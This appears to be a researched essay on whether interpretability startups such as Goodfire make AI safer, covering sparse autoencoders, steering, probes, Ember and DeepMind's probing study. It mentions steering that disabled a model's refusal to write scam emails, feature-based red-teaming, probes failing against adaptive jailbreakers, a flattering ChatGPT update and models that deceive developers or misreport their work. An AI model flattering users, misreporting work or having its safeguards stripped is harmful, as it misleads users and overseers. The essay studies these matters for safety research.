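# Commercial interpretability startups: does selling tools to industry make AI safer?

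## How selling interpretability tools is supposed to make AI safer

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network works internally, as opposed to testing only its outputs. Until recently it was almost purely a research subject, studied mostly at universities and a few large AI companies. Since 2024 a handful of organisations have tried to get the rest of industry to use it. Goodfire, a venture-funded company in San Francisco, sells interpretability tools and services. Transluce, a nonprofit, builds and shares tools for examining AI models. Apollo Research began by testing AI models for dangerous behaviour and now also sells monitoring software. All three say their work should make AI safer, and Goodfire and Apollo Research think selling their products helps.

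Outsiders can't easily tell whether selling interpretability tools makes AI safer. A company that buys a tool to stop its chatbot from inventing refund policies has no special interest in whether another company's much more powerful model will one day deceive its developers. Something has to connect that sale to the risk of deception, and the proposed connections are easier to judge after learning what the tools are.

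### What the tools do

A large language model (LLM) splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one. At every layer of the network, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. In the sentence "The bridge was red", the token "bridge" might become 0.31, −1.7, 0.02 and a few thousand other numbers. Nobody can tell what such a list means by reading it. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that the model spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

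A feature is a pattern in a model's activations that corresponds to something a person can name. Anthropic's best-known example, from Claude 3 Sonnet, corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active on mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese and Russian, and on a picture of it.

Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on a large set of activations. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder takes the activation vector h, which has d numbers, and produces a vector z with m numbers, where m is much larger than d. For any one token, only a few entries of z are nonzero. The SAE then approximates h as a weighted sum, h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ, where each vᵢ is a fixed direction learned in training. Because so few terms are nonzero, the approximation works best when each direction represents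 something that recurs in the data. For example, the activation for the token "bridge" might be roughly 8.1 times a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge plus 2.4 times a direction for the colour red (invented numbers), which a person can interpret. Researchers can't find a sensible name for some directions, and the list of features remains incomplete. Anthropic estimated that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet with this method would take far more computing than training the model did.

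Steering means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering features while the model runs, in effect by adding a multiple of vᵢ to h. When Anthropic turned the bridge feature far up and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when Anthropic forced on the feature for scam emails. So features affect behaviour, not just accompany it, and steering can remove a safeguard as easily as it can add one.

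A probe is simpler than an SAE: it is a classifier that looks for one property in a model's activations. To train one, developers collect prompts labeled, for example, "asks for help with a cyberattack" or "doesn't", run them through the model, and fit weights that separate the two groups. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights were 2 and −1, the score would be 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes of this kind, with some refinements, to catch cyberattack requests to its Gemini models.

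The usual alternative to a probe is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the text and answers a question such as "Is this user asking for help with a cyberattack?" A judge needs only a good prompt, with no access to the first model's internals, but one about as capable as the model it monitors can double the cost. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they sent the judge the 8% of cases where the probe's output was uncertain, the error rate fell below that of either alone, though the error bars are wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar pattern with smaller judges. A company with a lot of traffic therefore has a financial reason to want probes, regardless of its views on safety.

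A vendor can sell most of what people do with a model's activations: a catalogue of the model's features, steering controls, ready-made probes, or researchers' time to apply these to a customer's model. The forum writer Strad describes Goodfire's first product, Ember, as a mixture of steering and classifiers built on features. A vendor can also sell LLM judges, but so can any software company.

The market is limited because a business that rents a closed model over the internet gets text but no activations, so it can run a judge on that model but not a probe. The natural buyers are developers that own their model and companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. That second group may be growing, as Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reported a sudden interest in such models in the US tech industry. Buyers also have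 to value what SAE features add to a probe. Spanioli and David note that probes built on these features don't consistently beat plain ones, despite the extra computing. Their own version, which reduces a decision to a few logical rules over named features, averaged 80.49% accuracy across 24 tasks, against 81.66% for a probe with the full set of features. The best ordinary probe was also more accurate than the rule-based version, but it offered no readable rule. A bank that must justify a decision might pay for the rule, but a company that only wants to stop bad outputs probably wouldn't.

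### Four premises

Eric Ho made an early version of the commercial argument in a December 2023 forum post, which Contrary Research links to the founding of Goodfire. Others have added to it since. The fullest statement is *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), which Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, published as Apollo turned from a sponsored nonprofit project into a company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means systems that can do AI safety research themselves.) Together these writers rely on four premises, and anyone who rejects one of them has reason to reject at least part of the conclusion.

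For sales of interpretability tools to make AI safer, buyers' problems have to overlap with the ones safety researchers worry about. A bank that can't explain why a model turned down a mortgage and a researcher who can't tell whether a model is lying both seem to lack a reliable way to read the model's reasons. But Hobbhahn grants that much of the demand is for other things. Many companies want models that don't leak private data or give in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards), while few have cause to pay for protection against a model that schemes against its developers. On Hobbhahn's account, the overlap occurs where both kinds of work need the same missing method, or where a fix for today's problem also helps with a later one, as access controls help against both human intruders and misbehaving models. The best objection is in Ho's own post, which says that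 most of the behaviours companies would monitor for "would be mundane". A firm that builds what such customers ask for may mainly get better at detecting those behaviours.

Founders tend to lead with the argument about money. Ho argued that donors' generosity caps a nonprofit's growth, while a startup can draw on venture capital and later on revenue. He guessed that companies would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Hobbhahn makes a similar comparison with IT security, which is 5 to 10% of the IT market. The founders want to fill a large funding gap. Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* compared $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, though those figures are old. Mawby and Landes (2026), in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, put venture capital in AI at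 about $190 billion for 2025. They also point to one startup, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $180 million in a single round, comparable to a year's grants from some of the largest AI safety funders. Hobbhahn expects the need for money to grow, because automated safety research could make good use of $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027.

Less venture money is available to other startups than the total suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic alone took over 60% of what was committed to US startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios. Kat Woods also objects, in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, that money only helps an organization move faster, which is worthless if it is going in the wrong direction, and that in AI safety it is easy to do harm while believing you are helping. Woods concedes that researchers turned down by the few big donors may have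 no other way to pay for expensive work.

Even if the money comes in and is spent on research, it does little about the largest risks unless methods that work on a customer's model carry over to frontier models, the most capable general models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others train. Hobbhahn calls this "a very load-bearing assumption". He expects AGI to grow out of today's kind of model, and thinks that anyone who expects otherwise should not be convinced by the rest of the argument. The evidence on model size is encouraging. Anthropic went from using SAEs on a toy model in October 2023 to using them on a commercial Claude model seven months later, and Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 interview with Ho, mentions SAEs on a model of 671 billion parameters. But methods can fail even when the model stays the same. Google DeepMind's early probes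 failed when prompts got longer, and even the improved ones did little against attackers who adapt. A model that hides its intentions would be a harder case than a long prompt. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* defends the claim in its title, though it leaves room for breakthroughs by automated researchers.

The last premise is that the tools help safety more than they speed up progress in capabilities (what AI systems can do). *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues that they do if people use them correctly, though it adds that this won't hold for every tool. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), the consultancy AE Studio argues that so many more people work on capabilities than on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) that an accidental boost to capabilities from a safety startup would make little difference.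 This argument has some merit, since the same amount of work advances a small field more than a large one. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* argues the opposite, that AI companies will use a view of their models' internals to find inefficiencies and build better products, which brings dangerous systems closer. It cites one example, a design for faster language models called Hyena, whose creators said that benchmarks from interpretability research had informed such designs. That is thin evidence for a general effect, but it does show that interpretability research can contribute to capabilities.

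A version of the same worry arises even without a research breakthrough. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay who was thinking of building safety monitors asked whether they just make AI reliable enough to sell, and whether companies would deploy less AI without them. Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would make AI products more useful, but thought it unlikely that they would advance the frontier of AI capabilities. A commenter on Mawby and Landes went further and called AI's failures "an important brake". Whether this is a problem depends on whether slower adoption is itself a gain, which research on probes or features can't settle. People who think it is a gain will see a successful interpretability company as partly harmful.

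### The argument from track record

Much of the wider debate over for-profit safety work draws on history instead of examining the premises, and OpenAI is the usual example. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit*, listing arguments against its own position, says that OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement by 2024, the year roughly half of its safety researchers left. Critics of Mawby and Landes claimed more generally that safety companies nearly always end up making things worse. The reply was that Anthropic is the strongest example but a mixed one, and that there are too few cases to establish a pattern.

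In a 2025 forum thread, *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, one participant wrote that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done net harm, then narrowed this to companies that build general frontier models. Others named interpretability startups, including Goodfire, as an easy case of a good startup, though one of them added that the understanding has to be real and provable. The evidence seems to support treating these startups differently, because the frightening precedents are companies that build powerful models, and a company that sells tools for examining them faces different temptations. One commenter raised the more awkward business question of who the customer is, when the big AI companies have better tools and more money than any startup and still don't seem to put much effort into the problem.

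Founders and sympathetic investors mostly answer that a market will develop. Andon Labs, itself a startup, concedes that the AI safety market is very small but expects people to pay once they feel the problems. Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund invests early in safety and security companies and, according to his *Accelerating Safely*, helps them work out how to make something customers want. Mawby and Landes argue that the pressure to sell is useful because a company finds out when nobody wants its product, whereas a grant-funded project can go on for years by persuading grantmakers.

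Selling tools shows a company what customers will pay for, which may not be what makes AI safer. Hobbhahn, who runs a company himself, calls this risk "getting pulled sideways". A firm might start by selling safety evaluations to AI developers, then find that they pay more for capability tests and for environments in which to train new models. Or it might find the developers too small a market and drift towards ordinary business customers, with no clear account of how that work carries over to AI safety. Hobbhahn writes that there is some argument for nearly every such step being better for safety in the long run, and that people inside the company find it very hard to tell when the argument is true. Even for monitoring, the product he thinks most promising, he says the case "has not yet been verified in practice".

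### Amodei's essay, and what frontier developers build themselves

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described a race between understanding AI and building it. Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would show whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to jailbreaks. He bet strongly that the field would achieve this within five to ten years, but worried that systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As evidence that the tools were becoming practical, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some using interpretability tools, found it.

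Amodei writes in the essay that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, and that the law keeps it out of mortgage assessment because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that will pay for explanations, and he wrote that competitors who disliked the prospect should invest more in interpretability themselves. Safety could spread through this rivalry between developers without any independent vendor. Anthropic was also investing in interpretability startups, including Goodfire. Amodei thought it too early for governments to require interpretability scans, because nobody yet knew what a law should ask for. Mawby and Landes argue that vendors can help make such requirements possible, because governments can mandate safety once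 companies can buy it.

Frontier developers have since built many interpretability tools themselves. Google DeepMind's probes now run in public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic used SAE features and other interpretability methods in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic. One copy of a model describes an activation in plain English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for a close match. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the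 prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. The descriptions also contain invented details, such as a king the text never mentions, so the researchers rely on recurring themes instead. The method is still some way short of a reliable scan, and the 2027 goal is a few months away. Anthropic has released the code and trained versions for open models. Startups can build on these, but they must also compete with a free tool.

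### One adoption chain, with invented numbers

An adoption chain is the series of steps from a research method to a product, a buyer, regular use and finally a change in safety. The numbers here are invented and only show how the values for each step multiply together.

Suppose 100 companies buy an interpretability tool. A year later, 40 still use it, and the rest have finished a trial or found that an LLM judge was good enough. Thirty of the 40 use it to fix tone, formatting or the wording of product descriptions, and 10 use it on a behaviour that matters for safety, such as attempts at misuse or a model that misreports what it has done. One of those 10 trains frontier models. That customer represents 1% of sales (0.4 × 0.25 × 0.1), and its purchase doesn't make AI safer if it looks at the results and releases the model unchanged.

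Suppose a vendor has 100 customers, one of which uses its tool for safety. Doubling sales to the same kinds of customer would raise the number using it for safety to two. A vendor with a twentieth of the original sales, only five customers, all frontier developers, would also reach two if two of them used the tool for safety. Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of the effect on safety without a breakdown of who bought the tool and why, and the more profitable vendor could easily be the one that does less for safety per customer.

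Not everyone would accept the last step. Mawby and Landes compare AI with card payments, where every company that handles a payment can catch some fraud and it would be odd to leave the job to the banks. Most AI runs outside the companies that develop frontier models, and on this view all 10 safety users count. Hobbhahn welcomes the extra layers but thinks the greatest opportunity to improve safety is still at the companies that build the most advanced systems. The fair count depends on the danger. It is 10 for misuse of a model already in service or an agent that deletes a customer's database, but one for a frontier model that deceives its developers during testing.

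The chain also leaves out research. All 100 customers pay the startup, and if their fees support work that a frontier developer later picks up from a published paper, even the company fixing its product descriptions has contributed something to safety. This only works if the startup does that research and publishes it.

So there are four questions to ask of each organisation. First, who uses the tool, and who pays for it? Second, what do they use it for? A partnership announcement is weak evidence of this, and an account of a particular behaviour that someone caught or changed with the tool is much better. Third, what does the organisation do when revenue and safety diverge? Hobbhahn's examples of drift suggest what to look for. A legal form such as the public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit, matters only as far as it changes what the organisation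 does in these cases. Fourth, what does the organisation publish, and does that include results that make its own product look worse?

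## Goodfire's founding case and first product, 2024 to 2025

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together for years at RippleMatch, a recruiting startup that Ho started. According to Contrary Research, both left in 2023 because they had come to believe that reducing AI risk was the most important problem to work on. Balsam suggested to Ho that startups were a largely untried way to do AI research, and Ho then wrote his December 2023 forum post. McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability "useful". He contacted Ho and Balsam after writing a document with ideas much like theirs.

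Ho predicted in his post that startups working on short-term safety problems "would inadvertently position themselves to tackle long-term risks over time". If this does happen inadvertently, Goodfire could take whatever work paid best and still do good.

### What Goodfire told its different audiences

In August 2024 Goodfire was speaking mainly to developers and investors. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Myra Deng (2024) presented the company as a maker of debugging tools. She cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders had suffered at least one bad consequence of a model's unintended behaviour, and wrote that interpretability could save developers expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompt writing. The lead investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners, called the tools a critical layer of the "AI stack". Ho mentioned safer AI alongside more reliable and more beneficial AI. The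 announcement mentions catastrophic risks once, in the standard company description at the end. Ho made a similar pitch to VentureBeat, describing a process of mapping which parts of a network handle which concepts, showing developers the parts that cause a problem, and letting them change those parts.

Goodfire described itself quite differently to potential recruits. In the September 2025 version of its *About Us* page, it gave its goal as "enabling a safe transition into a post-AGI world" and its mission as understanding and designing superintelligent AI. It said its staff had "a small amount of time to do something incredibly hard and meaningful". The page ended with a short invitation to companies that might want to hire Goodfire.

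Investors described Goodfire in both ways when it raised another $50 million in April 2025. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, says the team will help businesses understand and control their AI systems. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic also invested, says that people's understanding of AI has to keep pace with its capabilities. Das told Fast Company, in *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*, that law and finance have sensitive uses where nobody can rely on a black box. Ho told Sequoia Capital that he thought Goodfire was Anthropic's first investment. He also argued that Goodfire should exist outside the big AI companies because an interpretability team inside one of them mostly studies its employer's models, whereas an independent company can compare language, image and genomics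 models and offer a third party's view.

Ho's July 2025 essay for Goodfire, *On Optimism for Interpretability*, seems to address researchers and their potential funders. It opens with failures at the largest AI developers, such as the ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was "off" before release, and Ho argues that interpretability tools might have let them trace that feeling to a specific change in the model. He lists alignment and auditing as the first applications, then debugging, editing and scientific discovery. He guesses that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and he wants many more. He writes that making AI safer "alone would justify the effort", but that the larger aim is to unlock AI's full potential.

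Safety looks like a real goal of the founders, since Ho was making the safety argument before he had a company or anything to sell. It is also a selling point, though in a weaker sense of "safety". In the seed announcement, "safe" mostly means that a business can deploy a model without unpleasant surprises, while on the company page it means that humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence. Goodfire could deliver everything it offered developers in 2024 without contributing anything to the second kind of safety. None of the four statements explains how the company would choose between a project that matters for safety and one that pays better.

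### How Ember worked

Goodfire's first product sold access to a model's internals. The company released a preview in September 2024, built on a small version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. On 23 December 2024 it launched Ember, which also covered the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted interpretability API, meaning that Goodfire ran the models on its own servers and customers' programs sent requests to them.

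The method is set out in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and the company used broadly the same one for the larger model. Goodfire first ran a large collection of real chatbot conversations through Llama and saved the activations from one layer. It then trained an SAE on them. With h for an activation and z₁ to zₘ for the feature values, as before, and ĥ for the SAE's approximation of h, training tries to make this sum small:

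‖h − ĥ‖² + β(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term grows when the approximation is poor, and the second, weighted by β, grows when the SAE uses many features or large values. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives a count of 121 active features for the 70B model. SAEs trained on ordinary web pages produced interesting features, but these didn't transfer well to chat.

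At this stage a feature is only a position in a list. To name it, Goodfire collected text that activated it, some weakly and some strongly, and asked Claude what the examples had in common. To check the label, Goodfire gave it to a language model, which had to pick out text that activated the feature from text that didn't. The labels tended to be poor for many of the most influential features, which often activate on punctuation or on special tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Claude would describe the punctuation and miss whatever the model being studied was storing there.

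Customers could find features by searching the labels, or by supplying two sets of example chats and getting the features that best separated them. They could also describe a behaviour in a short prompt, and a function called Auto Steer would select features and set their strengths. Contrary Research gives the price as $1.90 per million tokens for the 70B model and $0.35 for a smaller one.

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ never fully captures an activation h, so h = ĥ + ε, where ε is the leftover part. When a customer steered a model by changing feature i from zᵢ to zᵢ′, Ember rebuilt ĥ with the new value and added the same ε back. This gave h + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)vᵢ, where vᵢ is the feature's direction. Raising a feature from 0 to 3, for example, added three times its direction to the activation, which the model then processed through its remaining layers. Keeping ε unchanged protected abilities that the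 SAE failed to capture, but it also left customers with no control over anything the model represented only in ε, including any bad behaviour.

For monitoring, Ember read the feature values without changing them. A developer could set a rule such as "when the feature for coding requests passes this threshold, switch to a longer set of coding instructions". A safety rule could turn up the feature for refusing when a feature associated with jailbreaks became active.

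### A pirate explains the Andromeda Galaxy

On the day Ember launched, Goodfire published *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which includes an example of steering. The researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude graded each answer from 0 to 100 on whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared. At around 0.5, the style changed completely and the score jumped. At 0.6, the model still had most of its facts right, apart from the size of the galaxy. By 1.0, many facts were wrong, and the model had started giving astronomical quantities in knots and other nautical units, at scales much closer to everyday life. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but Claude gave the answer a high score because nobody had asked it to check the facts. Goodfire pointed out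 this flaw itself and wrote that the mechanism behind the loss of facts was unknown.

A customer could easily have the same problem. Someone who steers a support bot to be warmer, and measures only warmth, may not notice that it has started to misstate the returns policy. Ho had told VentureBeat in August 2024 that users could make "very precise changes" to a model. By April 2025 he was telling Fast Company that this kind of intervention "remains crude", and he later told Sequoia Capital that Goodfire had not yet worked out how to make surgical edits without side effects. He made this fairly candid correction to business readers and investors, not only to other researchers.

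In its September preview, Goodfire found that some features steered the model reliably while others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Encouraging a behaviour usually took one feature, but preventing one often took several. The researchers suspected that the model repairs itself when a single feature is suppressed. Most safety uses involve preventing a behaviour, which is the harder task.

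Steering also competes with prompting. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to make a Llama model obsessed with the tower, got better results from SAE steering than an earlier benchmark had suggested were possible. But it reports that a plain instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) still worked better. Where a prompt is enough, a steering vendor has little to sell. The case for steering would be stronger for a behaviour that persists despite instructions.

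### Safety uses, advertised and documented

Goodfire subtitled Ember's launch post "Scaling Interpretability for Frontier Model Alignment" and listed preventing jailbreaks among the uses it was most excited about. It wrote that turning up refusal whenever a jailbreak pattern appeared could make a model far more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost", and tested a model built this way on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak dataset. The pirate example makes the claim about performance hard to accept for steering in general. The claim is more plausible for conditional steering, which leaves most requests alone, though the model would still respond worse to innocent prompts that the detector mistook for jailbreaks.

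People can also use these tools to attack a model. Goodfire worked with Haize Labs, which tests AI systems by trying to break them, to find weaknesses by using features to provoke unwanted behaviour. To limit misuse, Goodfire screened the API's inputs and outputs and removed harmful features, which safety researchers could request by email. It removed about 30% of features for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B, including dead features, which never become active. Goodfire also promised safety evaluations that would form the basis of a "Responsible Scaling Plan" as its interpretability work grew.

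Much less is on record about what customers did. The launch post names Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, Apollo Research and Haize Labs as early users. It lists three uses: improving scores on safety benchmarks, making discoveries from scientific models, and working on how a model handles personal data. It doesn't specify which user did what or give any results. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024. Contrary Research reports that they worked on detecting attacks and making models unlearn hazardous behaviour. It also reports that several frontier developers use Ember in internal evaluation, but doesn't name them. Socket's *ember-inspect* page describes a small library for running steered Ember models through Inspect, an evaluation framework, but its example is a general knowledge test.

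The best-described case of fixing a particular behaviour is a demonstration. In 2025, Goodfire's Mark Bissell showed an audience how to inspect a Llama model's failure to keep something confidential and then steer the feature involved. AI Engineer, which published an account of the talk, describes the result as narrow, in that a particular failure can be inspected and changed. This is still better evidence than a list of partners. Ember clearly moved along the adoption chain from research to a product and some users, but there is little evidence of regular use and no documented case of a developer holding back or changing a frontier model because of something it found with Ember.

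In February 2026, about fourteen months after launch, Goodfire deprecated Ember's SAE interface and API. Researchers have continued to use the SAEs because Goodfire had released them for anyone to download in January 2025. Goodfire's download page for the 70B version sent readers to Ember for the feature labels, so closing Ember would have left them without labels. But Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, had added Goodfire's SAE with its own labels. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* attributes the addition to popular demand and mentions researchers who needed the SAE to answer reviewers at an academic conference.

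### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

The main technical doubt about Ember, which applied to any product built on SAEs, came in March 2025 from the Google DeepMind team that McGrath had helped to start. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had put a lot of work into SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs were useful for a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small open chat model.

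The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. They also made some prompts harmless without removing the alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The key test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises not used in training.

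They expected SAEs to do well here. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can pick up coincidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for a real concept, should be less prone to this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers measured AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe with one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

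Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's approximation ĥ in place of h, the probe's score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the improved ones. Customers would probably care most about the unfamiliar prompts, since attackers keep inventing new ones.

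SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. One feature separated the two training sets very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team cleaned the data before running the final comparison, which helped the ordinary probe too, so they note that the comparison somewhat understates the value of SAEs. They still stopped giving priority to basic SAE research and guessed that the field had invested too much in it. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring strange behaviour.

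One task with one model family is limited evidence, but other studies had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares probes on 113 datasets, and under each set of conditions the SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, one of Ember's named partners, in which ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tests how well linear probes and SAE features recognise whether a model can answer a question from the text it has. On familiar data, the linear probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best SAE features about 0.8. Results on unfamiliar data were mixed, and a few SAE features matched the probes.

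However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE probes using each feature's highest value across the prompt did better than probes on raw activations. Smith and colleagues also tried maximum values but gained little, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

The strong performance of simple probes was good for safety but awkward for a company whose main product was a catalogue of SAE features. Training a good SAE on a 70-billion-parameter model takes money and expertise, so a vendor can charge for it, whereas a competent engineer can train an ordinary probe without a vendor's help.

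### The replies, and what Goodfire did next

McGrath replied on the social network X. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who took part in the discussion, copied it to the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers post their work. McGrath said he preferred to talk about "interpreter models rather than SAEs" because Goodfire was committed to the goal, not the details of the method. He was excited about training without labels because he saw it as the only way to learn something new. This is a reasonable point about discovery, since a probe finds only what someone has already thought to label. But training without labels doesn't help much with the jailbreak detection Goodfire had advertised, where the customer knows what to look for.

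Marks objected on more technical grounds that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that cope better with unfamiliar data, so the experiment tested a guess about how classifiers generalise more than it tested SAEs. He added that when a plain classifier wins, the task may never have needed interpretability, which is worse news for the field as a whole. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one factor in changing his mind, along with several failed applications and known defects in SAEs. But he thought such a large gap still counted against SAEs, because people need to detect harmful intent. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he said, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

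Both sides of the argument think SAEs are good for coming up with hypotheses about what a model is doing. Marks mainly hopes they will help where nobody can collect data that isolates the problem. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. Researchers can find the features for gender and remove them, even if gender and profession always coincide in their labelled data. A lie detector might need something similar, because "what the model believes" and "what the human wants to hear" may coincide throughout the training data. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well in the biography example, which makes the example less impressive. If he is right about harder cases like lie detection, though, they are closer to what safety researchers worry about than ordinary jailbreak filtering is.

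Goodfire kept working with SAEs for a while. In April 2025 it released two for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a model of that kind or size. In October the company published its best counter-evidence. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for personal data generalised from synthetic training examples to real messages much better than other probes did. This kind of generalisation had failed in DeepMind's test. Goodfire's result came from a real customer's problem, but the company had an interest in the result.

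Building for users also seems to have improved the research a little. In *Play with SAEs on Llama 3*, a forum post from the time of the preview, Goodfire said that expecting people to use the product had raised the quality of what SAEs could do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up to the critics' study of 113 datasets, supports this. It credits Goodfire with training SAEs for good steering, when most researchers aimed for a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. But Goodfire found that the SAEs that steer best are probably not the ones that classify best, so a single SAE behind one API had to compromise between the two.

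By mid-2025, Ho was already considering alternatives to SAEs. He told Sequoia Capital that the concepts they extract "aren't totally clean yet", and that understanding a network fully might require rethinking its basic units. Even so, he predicted that the field would "figure it all out" in 2028. His July essay mentions parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights (the fixed numbers it learns in training) instead of its activations, which change with every input. By then, Lee Sharkey, who had led early work on SAEs for language models at Apollo Research, was working on weight-based methods at Goodfire.

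Doubts about SAEs continued. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on artificial data, SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features. Goodfire deprecated its API the same month. Its one-line notice gives no reason, so blaming the research results would be a guess, and weak demand or a better product could explain the decision just as well. By the summer of 2026 Goodfire was publishing work on the geometry of activations and on finding problems in training data before training starts. It was also promoting a new platform, Silico, for what it calls intentional design, which means using interpretability to guide what a model learns.

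## What Goodfire's customers have paid for

Goodfire describes two pieces of customer work in detail: a privacy filter for Rakuten, an early user of Ember, and a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease with the company Prima Mente. It has published much less about its other partners, and it rarely makes clear who paid. Goodfire labels both detailed accounts "customer stories" and lists Ember as the service it provided, so both companies probably paid, but neither account gives a price.

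The best clue to prices comes from The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 podcast interview with Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer. The host, Nathan Labenz, said Goodfire had done "7 figure deals with huge companies", and Balsam answered his next question without disputing the figure. Neither named a customer.

### Rakuten's privacy filter

Rakuten has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, and its AI agents send some of what those users type to outside model providers. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten wanted a filter to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before the text was sent. The filter had to miss very little, run cheaply on every message, and work in English and Japanese. Real customer data could not be used to train it.

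Goodfire therefore trained the filter on messages invented by a language model. Its researchers had no access to Rakuten's real messages during training, so they couldn't know how realistic the invented ones were.

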